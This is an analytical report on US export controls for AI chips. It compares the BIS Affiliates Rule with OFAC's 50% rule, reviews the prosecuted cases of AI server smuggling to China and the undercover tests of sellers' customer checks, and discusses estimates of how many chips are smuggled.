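BIS took its test from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, which has used a 50% rule since at least 2008. The early version applied only when one sanctioned person owned at least half of a company, according to Akin Gump's *New Sanctions Guidance Increases Due Diligence Burden on Companies* (2014). Two sanctioned partners could therefore own 49% each without bringing the company under the rule. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014) ended this by requiring their shares to be added together. Like BIS, OFAC counts the sanctioned person's indirect share in the chain with two 50% links as 50%, not 25%.

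The consequences differ, though, because a company that meets the Treasury's test is "blocked", which means Americans must freeze any of its property they hold and generally may not deal with it at all.

| | BIS Affiliates Rule | Treasury 50% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The exporter needs a licence, on the strictest owner's terms | Americans may not deal with the company without authorisation, and must freeze its property |
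| Companies covered | Foreign only | Foreign and American |
| Whose shares count together | Owners on any of the three lists | Blocked persons only, not those under lesser sanctions |
| Status in December 2026 | Suspended through January 10, 2027 | In force |

The Treasury's rule applies to Lantern only if Lantern is also under blocking sanctions. Many companies on the Entity List are not, so for now nobody has to add up the stakes those companies hold in other businesses.

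### Ownership on paper and control in practice

The Treasury's longer experience shows how owners respond to a percentage test. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire whom the United States sanctioned in December 2022. Potanin had been the ultimate beneficial owner of a Cypriot company, Sentimare, and transferred it to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each with one of his four minor children as its only beneficiary, which left him with no share on paper. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from passing through American banks, then sanctioned Sentimare and the foundations by name in June 2024. In another example from the guidance, a company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under a different name, with new nominal owners, and kept operating.

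OFAC holds that such transfers don't end a sanctioned person's interest in the property. It lists warning signs, including a sale on terms that make no commercial sense, a transfer to relatives, and a transfer made just before or after the sanctions. No single sign is decisive, and OFAC wants firms to weigh all the circumstances.

Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the $216 million penalty that the US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposed in 2025 on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that managed an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian, through his nephew. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked because no sanctioned person owned half of it. IPI Partners, a private equity firm, paid $11.5 million despite similar advice and written assurances that the investor was not acting for anyone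 under sanctions. The paper concludes that the 50% rule is now only the minimum a firm should check.

Davis Polk object that this erodes a clear rule firms had relied on. OFAC had chosen to look only at ownership because everyone could apply that test, and it has not explained how a firm might clear a customer who shows one of the new warning signs. Many of the signs also have innocent explanations. Someone facing sanctions may sell a company in a hurry because the buyer's bank demands a genuine break with the seller, and rich people put assets in trust for their children whether or not they are under sanctions.

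The penalties are weaker evidence about ordinary exporters than they seem, because GVA's senior managers had dealt with Kerimov personally and IPI's executives knew that he was the source of the money. The manufacturer in the example, however, has never heard of Lantern's connection to Brook. BIS also could not simply adopt the Treasury's reasoning, which depends on a sanctioned person's interest in property. BIS says that its own rules focus instead on the risk that a company will divert goods to its listed owner. If Lantern controls Brook through a nominee, BIS would have to show that Lantern really owns the shares or is a party to the sale, for instance as the end user.

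### Is the rule worth having?

The main argument for the Affiliates Rule is speed. Under the old standard, BIS has to discover a new subsidiary, put it to the committee and publish a rule before any restriction applies. The subsidiary can buy in the meantime. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company that Lantern owns is restricted from the day it exists. BIS needs no evidence against the new company, only proof of who owns it. The rule also makes a false statement about ownership more useful as evidence, because ownership now decides whether the sale needs a licence.

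The argument fails if the exporter can't find out who the owner is. MassPoint's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended for One Year* warns that ownership information is often not public and that screening software won't reliably contain it. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* says that exporters can't comply without information on a foreign customer's owners, up to the ultimate beneficial owner. This is the person who really owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register.

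Company registers often don't show who ultimately owns a company. Some do not publish shareholders. Others publish only the legal holder of the shares, who may be a nominee or another company in a country with a less informative register. Registrars may also accept filings without checking them, and accurate filings can go out of date. Firms that set up companies for clients should know who is behind them, but experiments have shown that some don't ask. BIS acknowledges that ownership structures are opaque and accurate data is hard to get in certain countries. The exporter can ask the customer for a shareholder list, but in Brook's case the customer has the most reason to lie.

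BIS answers that exporters should already be checking ownership to comply with the Treasury's rule, that vendors sell ownership data, and that it may publish guidance on particular companies or list them. BIS (2025) adds that an exporter can apply for a licence. But these measures don't reveal a hidden owner, and BIS generally presumes that it will refuse licences for sales to these parties. Its reply is more convincing for subsidiaries that operate openly. A large listed company may name dozens of them in its annual report, and under the old standard an exporter could read the report and still treat each one as unlisted.

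Once the rule returns, the government's free search tool will no longer be a complete guide to who is restricted, because it contains only named parties. Mondaq advises exporters to budget for commercial ownership-screening software and to start questioning their customers. A maker of AI servers with a few thousand valuable orders a year can afford that, but a small distributor of cheap parts may not be able to, even though it faces the same strict liability. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to only 245 more licence applications a year, but this figure leaves out the ownership checks on customers who turn out to be unrestricted, which are probably most of the cost.

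Lantern could also control Brook with a 49% stake, which is below the rule's threshold. BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold. A threshold of 25% would catch this version of Brook, but Lantern could respond by holding 24% and keeping the right to appoint the board, and exporters would have to trace many more small shareholdings. A test of control would follow Lantern's actual influence more closely but would create the uncertainty that Davis Polk complain about. BIS's compromise, a fixed percentage with a duty to inquire below it, seems reasonable if exporters do inquire. For subsidiaries whose ownership is visible, the rule is a clear improvement on the old standard.

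### An intermediary with no listed owner

Neither test would catch Brook as first described, with an independent owner and a private agreement to pass the servers on. Lantern has no shares in Brook to add up, and even a perfect register of beneficial owners would correctly show that Brook belongs to someone else. OFAC's guidance on sham transactions wouldn't help much even if Lantern were under Treasury sanctions, because the guidance mainly covers property in which the sanctioned person once had a documented interest, and Lantern never had one in Brook.

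The sale is still illegal under the ordinary rules on end users, and the Treasury also forbids dealing with a blocked person through a third party. However, the exporter has not seen the agreement that makes the sale illegal.

If the Affiliates Rule returns, it will give listed companies another reason to use buyers they don't own. But Lantern has less control over such a buyer. If it owned Brook, it could dismiss a manager who kept the servers or sold them to someone else. Without ownership, it has to trust Brook with a very expensive shipment under an agreement it can hardly enforce in court, and it will probably have to offer Brook a generous margin. It also has to get the money to Brook, and a small trading firm that can suddenly pay for a large batch of AI servers may have difficulty explaining where its funds came from.

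## What do the AI chip smuggling cases show about how orders passed?

American prosecutors have charged people with running schemes much like Brook's. Between August 2025 and October 2026 the Justice Department announced six criminal cases over the diversion of AI chips to China, and prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, brought a seventh. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, which companies buy singly, on circuit boards or built into servers. Exporting the models in these cases to China required a licence whoever the buyer was, so the defendants had to hide the destination. They allegedly did this by naming a false buyer or end user outside China.

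Most of the claims below are allegations. A criminal complaint contains an investigator's sworn account, and a grand jury issues an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is much better evidence, but only against the defendant who enters it.

### The cases and where they stand

| Case | What was allegedly false | What accepted it | What exposed it, or the main evidence | Status |
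|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles area (August 2025) | The buyers, and labels describing GPUs as licensed | Export papers for Singapore and Malaysia | Payments from companies other than the stated buyers; messages on phones | Complaint against two people |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa (November 2025) | The buyer and the destination | A US distributor whose founder is also a defendant | Wire transfers from China | Indictment of four people |
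| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston (December 2025) | The buyer, the destination and the product label | A supplier's customer check; export papers | Agents stopped a shipment; an undercover agent watched the relabelling | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company; trial of Yuan and Gong postponed in June 2026 |
| Super Micro, New York (March 2026) | The end user, and later the servers shown to auditors | The manufacturer's internal approval and its August 2025 audit | Surveillance recordings and encrypted messages | Guilty plea by Sun; not-guilty plea by Liaw; Chang at large |
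| Zheng, Kelly and English, Atlanta (March 2026) | The buyer and the destination | Nothing: the sale failed | Doubts at the seller and the chipmaker; a tip with copies of emails | Complaints against three people |
| Keelung, Taiwan (August 2026) | Apparently the purpose of a purchase | Apparently a sale through an authorised reseller | A Taiwanese investigation that the manufacturer assisted | Indictment of nine people |
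| Greg Lui, San Gabriel Valley (October 2026) | The end users and the destination | Manufacturers that relied on his documents | Bank records and emails | Indictment |

In November 2026, US officials counted 17 defendants in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The six American cases in the table also have 17 defendants if Hsu's company is counted as one.

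Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025, the Justice Department announced that December. In the Super Micro case, the broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) dates the plea agreement to November 12. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so he may become a witness against his co-defendants. The court will sentence him on September 8, 2027.

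Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that his trial would begin on November 2, but EconoTimes now reports that he is due in court on May 3, 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive.

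EconoTimes also mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence in one of the five cases it covers, but doesn't identify the case. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The maximum sentence for violating export controls is 20 years.

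Hours after prosecutors announced the Houston case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips, one of the two models involved, to vetted customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that White House records about this decision might help prove their client's innocence, and Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the government to produce them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the exports had no licence at the time, regardless of later policy. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt then reversed himself in an order that also delayed the trial.

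### Buyers inside the United States

Brook was a foreign company, so the manufacturer that sold to it was the exporter and had to do the checks. In four of the American cases, the first buyer was a company in the United States. A sale from North Carolina to Texas is not an export, so the seller doesn't need an export licence. If the buyer later ships the goods abroad, it becomes the exporter and has to classify the item, screen the recipient and file the export papers. These requirements offer no protection if the buyer is the smuggler.

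Hsu's company is the best-documented example, because he has admitted the offence. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* recounts that he founded Hao Global in 2014 and that it did nothing until October 2024, when it began buying chips while operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. Over eight months it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, and paid $53 million. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the products had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export. The supplier had therefore warned its customer about the rules, but the warning got it only his signature. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US Attorney's description of Hao Global as a shell company with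 "virtually no assets or resources", so a visit to the office or a look at the company's accounts would probably have raised more serious questions.

On January 15, 2025, Hao Global received $1.5 million from a company called Fortune Global, according to court documents that The Wire China examined. Hsu sent the supplier, Lenovo, the same sum two days afterwards as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 circuit boards carrying 2,400 chips. Lenovo would have received an ordinary payment from its own customer. Hsu's bank could more easily have noticed that the money came from Fortune Global, but it probably would not have seen the order.

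Hsu then lied on the shipping papers. The first consignment, worth $10.8 million, was listed as "Computer Servers" when it left for Singapore in November 2024, and it went on to Hong Kong. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta. It was probably 32 boards with eight chips each, which The Wire China reports as the first instalment of the large order, although Covering Katy News describes it as 32 chips. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

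Two other men face separate charges from the same operation. Fanyue Gong allegedly obtained GPUs through straw purchasers (people who buy in their own name for someone else), who said the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that didn't exist, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The false labels were aimed at checks made after the sale, by freight companies or customs officers who, unlike the supplier, may have only the box and the paperwork to go on. An undercover agent watched the relabelling in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped to recruit people to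 inspect the mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal where the chips were going.

The front company in the Tampa case was called Janford Realtor. Two of the four defendants owned it, and the Justice Department says it never took part in a real estate transaction. According to the indictment, as described by Fortune (2025), the group first found customers in China who wanted Nvidia chips and then ordered through Janford and another American company. Prosecutors allege four exports, the first two of which took 400 A100 chips to China. A realtor ordering AI chips should have puzzled any supplier, but prosecutors say the person best placed to question it, Brian Raymond, was part of the scheme. Raymond, who founded an Alabama distributor, allegedly supplied the chips knowing where they would go. Tom's Hardware explains that his company had acquired them legally through official channels,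 so the firms that sold to it saw a normal hardware dealer.

The transfers from China in the Tampa case were small, at $3.89 million according to Tom's Hardware. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Lui allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, and used freight forwarders there to send the servers on. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. The packing list correctly gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination but didn't show where the servers would go next. Soon afterwards, an alleged conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*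 (2026).

Payments are part of the evidence against Lui as well. Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. BIS has long considered it a red flag when a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination, and a freight company paying for the goods seems at least as suspicious. In the ALX Solutions case, prosecutors say business records show payments from firms in Hong Kong and China that were not the stated buyers, according to Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County residents illegally exported 'sensitive' high-power AI microchips to China* (2025). ALX allegedly made at least 20 unlicensed or mislabelled shipments over nearly three years. It also marked some of its GPUs as licensed when it had never applied for a licence.

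### The Thai order that failed

One group placed a purchase order but got no further. According to the Justice Department, Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. That October, English, who claimed to represent a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained a chip that could not be exported to China without a licence. English signed certifications that the equipment was not for China or any other country with heightened export requirements, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*.

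The order looked acceptable on paper because the buyer was in a country to which exports needed no licence, and the order came with a signed statement about the destination. The seller could have relied on that statement under BIS's ordinary guidance if nothing else had seemed odd.

But both the server company and the chipmaker had to approve the sale, because the chipmaker vetted orders for servers containing its chips. The chipmaker reviewed this order and couldn't verify the ultimate buyer in Thailand, according to Briefly's *Three more charged with trying to smuggle GPUs to China*, which identifies the chipmaker as Nvidia. By January 2024 the talks concerned 232 servers for $61,788,560, or $266,330 each. On January 26 the server company wrote to English, copying Zheng and Kelly, that it was worried the servers would end up in China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling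 Case*, which identifies the seller as Supermicro (Super Micro's trade name), gives two reasons for the worry: the Thai company that was supposedly buying was not included in the emails, and Zheng's own company was in China. By February the purchases had apparently fallen through.

Neither reason required special data. Someone at the seller read the email thread and noticed that the customer wasn't on it. Screening software would have had no reason to flag a missing name. The chipmaker asked whether the buyer could be verified and treated the lack of an answer as a reason not to sell. An exporter that asks only whether there is evidence against a customer will approve many more orders.

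The defendants' private messages suggest the seller was right to worry. Zheng allegedly told Kelly to delete all references to China from some text and wrote, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", according to court records that Fortune (2026) quotes. Kelly answered that they had already shared the details with others.

The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro alerted law enforcement. CRN describes a tipster who supplied screenshots of the group's emails. The arrests still came more than two years after the purchase failed. The refusal had stopped that sale, but the three men could approach other sellers in the meantime. Tom's Hardware reports that they tried to buy more than 1,000 servers in all. Fortune reported in May 2026 that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

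### The replica servers

If CRN has correctly identified the seller in the Thai case, the Super Micro indictment describes a much larger scheme that the same manufacturer failed to stop. Both schemes began in 2023, and each used a buyer in Southeast Asia. The main difference is that two of the people accused of organising the larger scheme worked for the manufacturer.

Liaw sat on the server manufacturer's board and ran its business development, and Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name for customers in China whom brokers had already found. Many of the servers were made in the United States and went first to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then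 to the Southeast Asian company, and then to China in unmarked boxes. The Southeast Asian company's executives and the defendants allegedly prepared false records listing it as the end user so that the manufacturer would approve the orders.

This arrangement avoided the faults that made the Thai order fail. The supposed customer placed its own orders, and the people who vouched for it inside the manufacturer were senior colleagues of the staff who had to check it. The manufacturer also had a commercial reason to be satisfied. The buyer became one of its largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in a single quarter, according to the Russian ServerNews report *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*.

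The buyer ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often say that the defendants diverted that amount. The Justice Department gives a specific figure for diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China. The total diverted could be close to $2.5 billion, but the published allegations don't establish that.

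In August 2025, after the servers had been delivered, the manufacturer's compliance team audited them and recorded 2,107. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team was counting replicas that didn't work. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of these. According to the indictment, as reported in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense, while Sun sent photographs and videos of the replicas.

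An audit of this kind can fail if the auditor doesn't look or if what the auditor looks at is fake. Sending a more conscientious auditor fixes only the first problem, because a person counting boxes, or even server cases, can't tell whether a machine works without switching it on.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. The night before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker moving labels and serial numbers onto replicas. EconoTimes reports that Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but don't say whether the inspectors believed it. Three months later, all the defendants except Chang were in custody. Sun has pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct justice, so the deception is better established than Liaw's part in it.

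Supermicro pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, and said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and evaded its controls. If the indictment is right, the conduct did evade those controls, but the evasion came partly from the top of the company. Compliance staff can't easily refuse a customer that a founder and board member has brought in.

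Officials quoted by Bloomberg think Nvidia should have noticed something wrong as well. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company that lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its servers would have needed. That figure is plausible, because $2.5 billion would buy about 9,400 servers at the price in the failed Thai order, and at roughly 10 kilowatts each they would draw 94 megawatts before cooling. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

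Nvidia rejects the criticism. Its spokesperson said that a start-up's growth plan isn't a red flag, and that a young company can use servers as security to raise money for the building that will house them. That is a fair answer for a first order, but less persuasive for a customer that keeps ordering for two years. It should have been less persuasive still after the August audit, since the servers were supposedly in storage. AI servers lose value quickly as newer models appear, so a company that had bought 2,107 of them for its own use would want them running. Construction delays could explain some idle stock, so this would have been a reason to ask questions rather than proof of diversion.

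Taiwanese prosecutors have brought a separate case over Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The Keelung indictment of August 24, 2026 names nine people and alleges that 74 of 130 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. Super Micro says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the seizure of 50 servers that someone had obtained by fraud after a sale to an authorised reseller. These are probably part of the same 130, although ServerNews doesn't make the connection. If so, Super Micro's own customer was genuine, and the false statement was made at the next sale, where Super Micro had less chance to check it.

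### What recurs

In all seven cases, the companies on the orders had names of their own rather than respelled versions of a listed company's name, and the published charges don't suggest that software missed a match it should have found. Better name matching would therefore have done little to stop the orders. As far as the evidence shows, the Affiliates Rule would also have done little, because prosecutors describe buyers who cooperated with Chinese customers for money and don't allege that a listed company owned half of any buyer.

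The routes are also similar. Every American case involves Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, apart from some of the Houston shipments. At the time, the chips could go to those countries without a licence, so no official had to examine the buyer before the goods left. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, most of these sales now need a licence. This should help most with a foreign buyer such as OBON, which would have to explain itself to officials who don't depend on its business. It would do less about someone like Hsu, because his exports were going to China and already needed a licence, and he described the goods as something else.

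In several cases, who ran the check mattered more than what it formally required. Raymond was both a supplier and an alleged conspirator. Liaw and Chang allegedly steered orders through their own employer's approval process. Hsu and Lui filled in the export papers for goods they were smuggling. The EAR's duty to inquire assumes that the exporter wants to know the truth, but according to the charges, these defendants already knew it.

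Where the public record shows how investigators discovered the scheme, the useful information usually came from outside the order: an agent in a warehouse, a tip with copies of emails, a camera, or a bank transfer. The Thai case is the exception, since the seller found the discrepancy in its own correspondence before shipping anything. It is the most encouraging of the seven cases for exporters, although the defendants had made the discrepancy fairly easy to find by leaving the customer out of the correspondence.

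### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

Prosecutors say most of these schemes delivered chips, but that share can't be treated as a success rate. A case enters the record only if somebody discovers the scheme, and a scheme that nobody discovers has by definition succeeded. If the six American cases were the only schemes, the authorities caught all of them, but there could equally have been 66 schemes, in which case they caught 9%.

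Failed attempts are missing from the court record too, because a seller that turns down a suspicious order usually has no proof of a crime and may simply stop replying. The Thai order led to a prosecution because the companies reported it and the defendants' messages survived. There may be many refused orders for every one that reaches a court, so the cases alone can't show whether the checks' unrecorded successes outnumber their unrecorded failures.

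The proportion that got through within a single case isn't informative either. About $50 million (31%) of the $160.8 million in chips that Hsu sought reached China. In the Keelung case the alleged share was 74 of 130 servers (57%), and in the Thai case it was zero. These figures mostly reflect when somebody intervened. If agents had stopped Hsu's shipments three months later, his share would have been higher even with the same supplier check.

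Prosecuted cases also give a distorted picture of how smuggling works, because some schemes are easier to catch than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 schemes use a buyer in the United States and another 100 operate entirely abroad, and that American prosecutors catch 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. An American buyer would then appear in 20 of the 22 cases, or 91%, although only half of all the schemes used one. This kind of bias is realistic because investigators can search a warehouse in New Jersey and arrest its owner, while Chang has stayed out of reach in Taiwan. The prominence of small American front companies in the table may therefore reflect the FBI's reach as much as smugglers' preferences. Careless people are probably overrepresented too, because those who write down what they are doing are easier to convict.

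Court records also appear long after the orders they describe. English placed the Thai order 29 months before his arrest, and Earthmade sold some of the servers in the Lui case in 2024. Few schemes that began in 2026 can have reached a court yet. Other cases are still under investigation. An inquiry into the Singapore company Megaspeed has produced no charges, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* notes that such investigations can end without any.

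The cases are better evidence of what is possible. If the central allegations against Liaw hold up, a single buyer ordered $2.5 billion worth of hardware with Nvidia chips from an established American manufacturer and passed a physical audit. Hsu's plea already establishes that a dormant company in an empty office could obtain tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips.

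## How often do the checks fail, and how much gets through?

Court cases cover only discovered schemes, so researchers have looked for other ways to judge the checks. Some have sent invented customers to real sellers and counted how many passed. Others have tried to estimate the total quantity of goods that reaches barred users. To convert one result into the other, researchers would need to know how many forbidden orders people place and how large those orders are.

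Checks can fail rarely and still let many chips through, so an estimate of how many get through is weak evidence of how well a typical seller checks its customers. If sellers of AI chips receive 100 forbidden orders a year for 1,000 chips each, and half of the orders pass, 50,000 chips get through. The same number gets through if the sellers stop 99 of the 100 orders and the last one is for 50,000 chips. The second scenario is plausible, given how much a single buyer ordered in the Super Micro case.

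### Tests with invented customers

Before placing any order, Lantern needs a company whose papers don't lead back to it, and it could get one from a corporate service provider. International standards require these firms to identify their clients. The largest test of the checks is *Global Shell Games*, for which Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to their real owners. Some of the supposed customers looked harmless, while others had the profile of a money launderer, a corrupt official or someone financing terrorism. Sharman's short account on the Global Anticorruption Blog, also titled *Global Shell Games* (2014), gives the number of invented identities as 21.

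Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and a fifth wanted no photo ID at all, according to Life & Letters (2014), a University of Texas magazine. These figures describe replies to an email soliciting offers, so some firms might still have asked for documents before completing a sale. Non-replies are also hard to interpret, because a firm may have been refusing the customer or may never have read the message.

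Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, used data from 1,639 of these firms in 176 countries. They varied the emails at random, so that some mentioned international law, some the threat of penalties and some norms of proper behaviour, while others contained a placebo. Because of the random assignment, any difference in the replies should come from the wording and not from the kind of firm that received it. Firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries. An exporter may therefore be wrong to relax its checks because a customer is registered in an OECD country.

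The percentages date from 2011–12. The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, bringing the total to more than 12,000 requests. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compare the two rounds with a dataset of changes in countries' secrecy and customer-check rules between 1990 and 2015. Many governments have formally tightened those rules. The first round is still good evidence that firms can ignore a rule for years, but it is too old to predict how many would ask for identification today.

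The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested sellers of controlled technology by having its investigators pose as domestic buyers. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes tests run between May 2008 and June 2009. It lists twelve items, seven with civilian as well as military uses. The investigators obtained all of them except an oscilloscope, which they did not buy because it cost more than $7,500. The distributor confirmed that it would have sold them one without any verification.

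In one purchase, GAO's invented company paid $735 for a triggered spark gap, a high-voltage switch for medical equipment that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. The manufacturer had new customers give their name and the intended use on a form, but it made no further inquiries and quoted a price for up to 100 more. The company also became a certified distributor of a military night-vision device, with no limit on the quantity it could obtain. The investigators then mailed dummy versions of two other items abroad, in coordination with foreign officials, and nobody in the United States detected the shipments.

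GAO's result of eleven out of twelve can't be treated as a failure rate, because GAO chose items that it knew foreign governments wanted and presented them as case studies, not as a random sample of sellers. Most of these sellers were also not required to run a check. An American firm selling to an American buyer had no legal duty to investigate that buyer, although it could be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the goods were going abroad. Alan Hao Hsu's company used the same gap to buy its chips fifteen years later.

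In 2017, GAO's undercover investigators obtained sensitive items from the Defense Logistics Agency, which transfers surplus military equipment to police forces and other law-enforcement bodies, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017). GAO said that the programme needed stronger controls and an assessment of its fraud risks, and Pentagon officials agreed. The Defense Logistics Agency had no sales targets to meet, so a commercial motive can't be the only reason checks fail. This is relevant to BIS's November 2026 rule, which sends more chip sales to officials for approval.

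### British tests of screening systems

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published newer results on list screening in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026). The FCA assessed more than 150 firms over about four years and ran test names through some of their screening systems. When a test name exactly matched the UK sanctions list, 90% of the alerts identified the right party. When the name differed slightly, such as by a minor spelling variation, 75% did. Both figures improved during the testing.

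As the FCA words them, the percentages are shares of alerts, so the firms did not necessarily miss 10% of exact names and 25% of variants. If a tester enters 100 listed names and the software raises 80 alerts, 72 of which point to the right party, then 90% of the alerts are correct, but the software has failed to identify 28 of the names. The FCA may instead have meant the share of test names that the firms found, in which case they did miss 10% and 25%. Some listed names certainly raised no alert, and in several cases the firm had to ask its software vendor why.

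Firms can't easily discover such misses from their own records. Among those that told the FCA they used automated or repeat screening, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened. Perhaps no sanctioned person had approached them, but a system that missed every sanctioned person would produce the same record. This is why the FCA's use of test names is valuable.

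An earlier FCA review, in 2022–23, covered over 90 firms, according to Bossieux in *FinCrime Dynamics newsletter*. The law firm Linklaters, summarising the findings, reported that some firms relied on outside screening tools without properly understanding how they were calibrated. The FCA was still finding this in 2026, though it saw problems coming to light sooner. Of the suspected breaches that firms reported in 2025, 35% concerned activity from earlier years, down from 48% in 2024.

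One of the FCA's case studies is closer to Brook than any of the test names are. A bank processed a payment for goods bound for Russia because a logistics company in a third country obscured the destination. The bank discovered this only after a similar payment raised an alert and staff looked back through its records. A test that uses names from the sanctions list can't measure how often that happens, because the intermediary's name is not on the list.

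Apparently no one has published a test in which an invented foreign buyer approached the companies that now sell AI servers. GAO could run one, but it might make sellers look better than they are, because an investigator has a few months and a modest budget to make a false customer convincing, while a real smuggler who expects to earn millions can spend much more. It could also make sellers look worse than they are if the investigators ordered only a few servers and the sellers reserved their most careful checks for large orders.

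### How many chips reach China

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, was published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In October 2023 they had given a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The new median is eleven times that figure, mainly because journalists had since found brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

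Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large batches from server makers or chipmakers and passing some on.

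For the first route, the total is the number of vendors in China multiplied by what each sells in a year. Reporters had counted about 70 distributors in July 2024, and the simulation varies this number from 38 to 150. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which adopts this part of the model, gives the range of sales per vendor as 204 to 12,000 chips a year. With 70 vendors, the total would be between 14,280 and 840,000 chips. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from sales per vendor, which outsiders know only from interviews with a few traders and the occasional contract.

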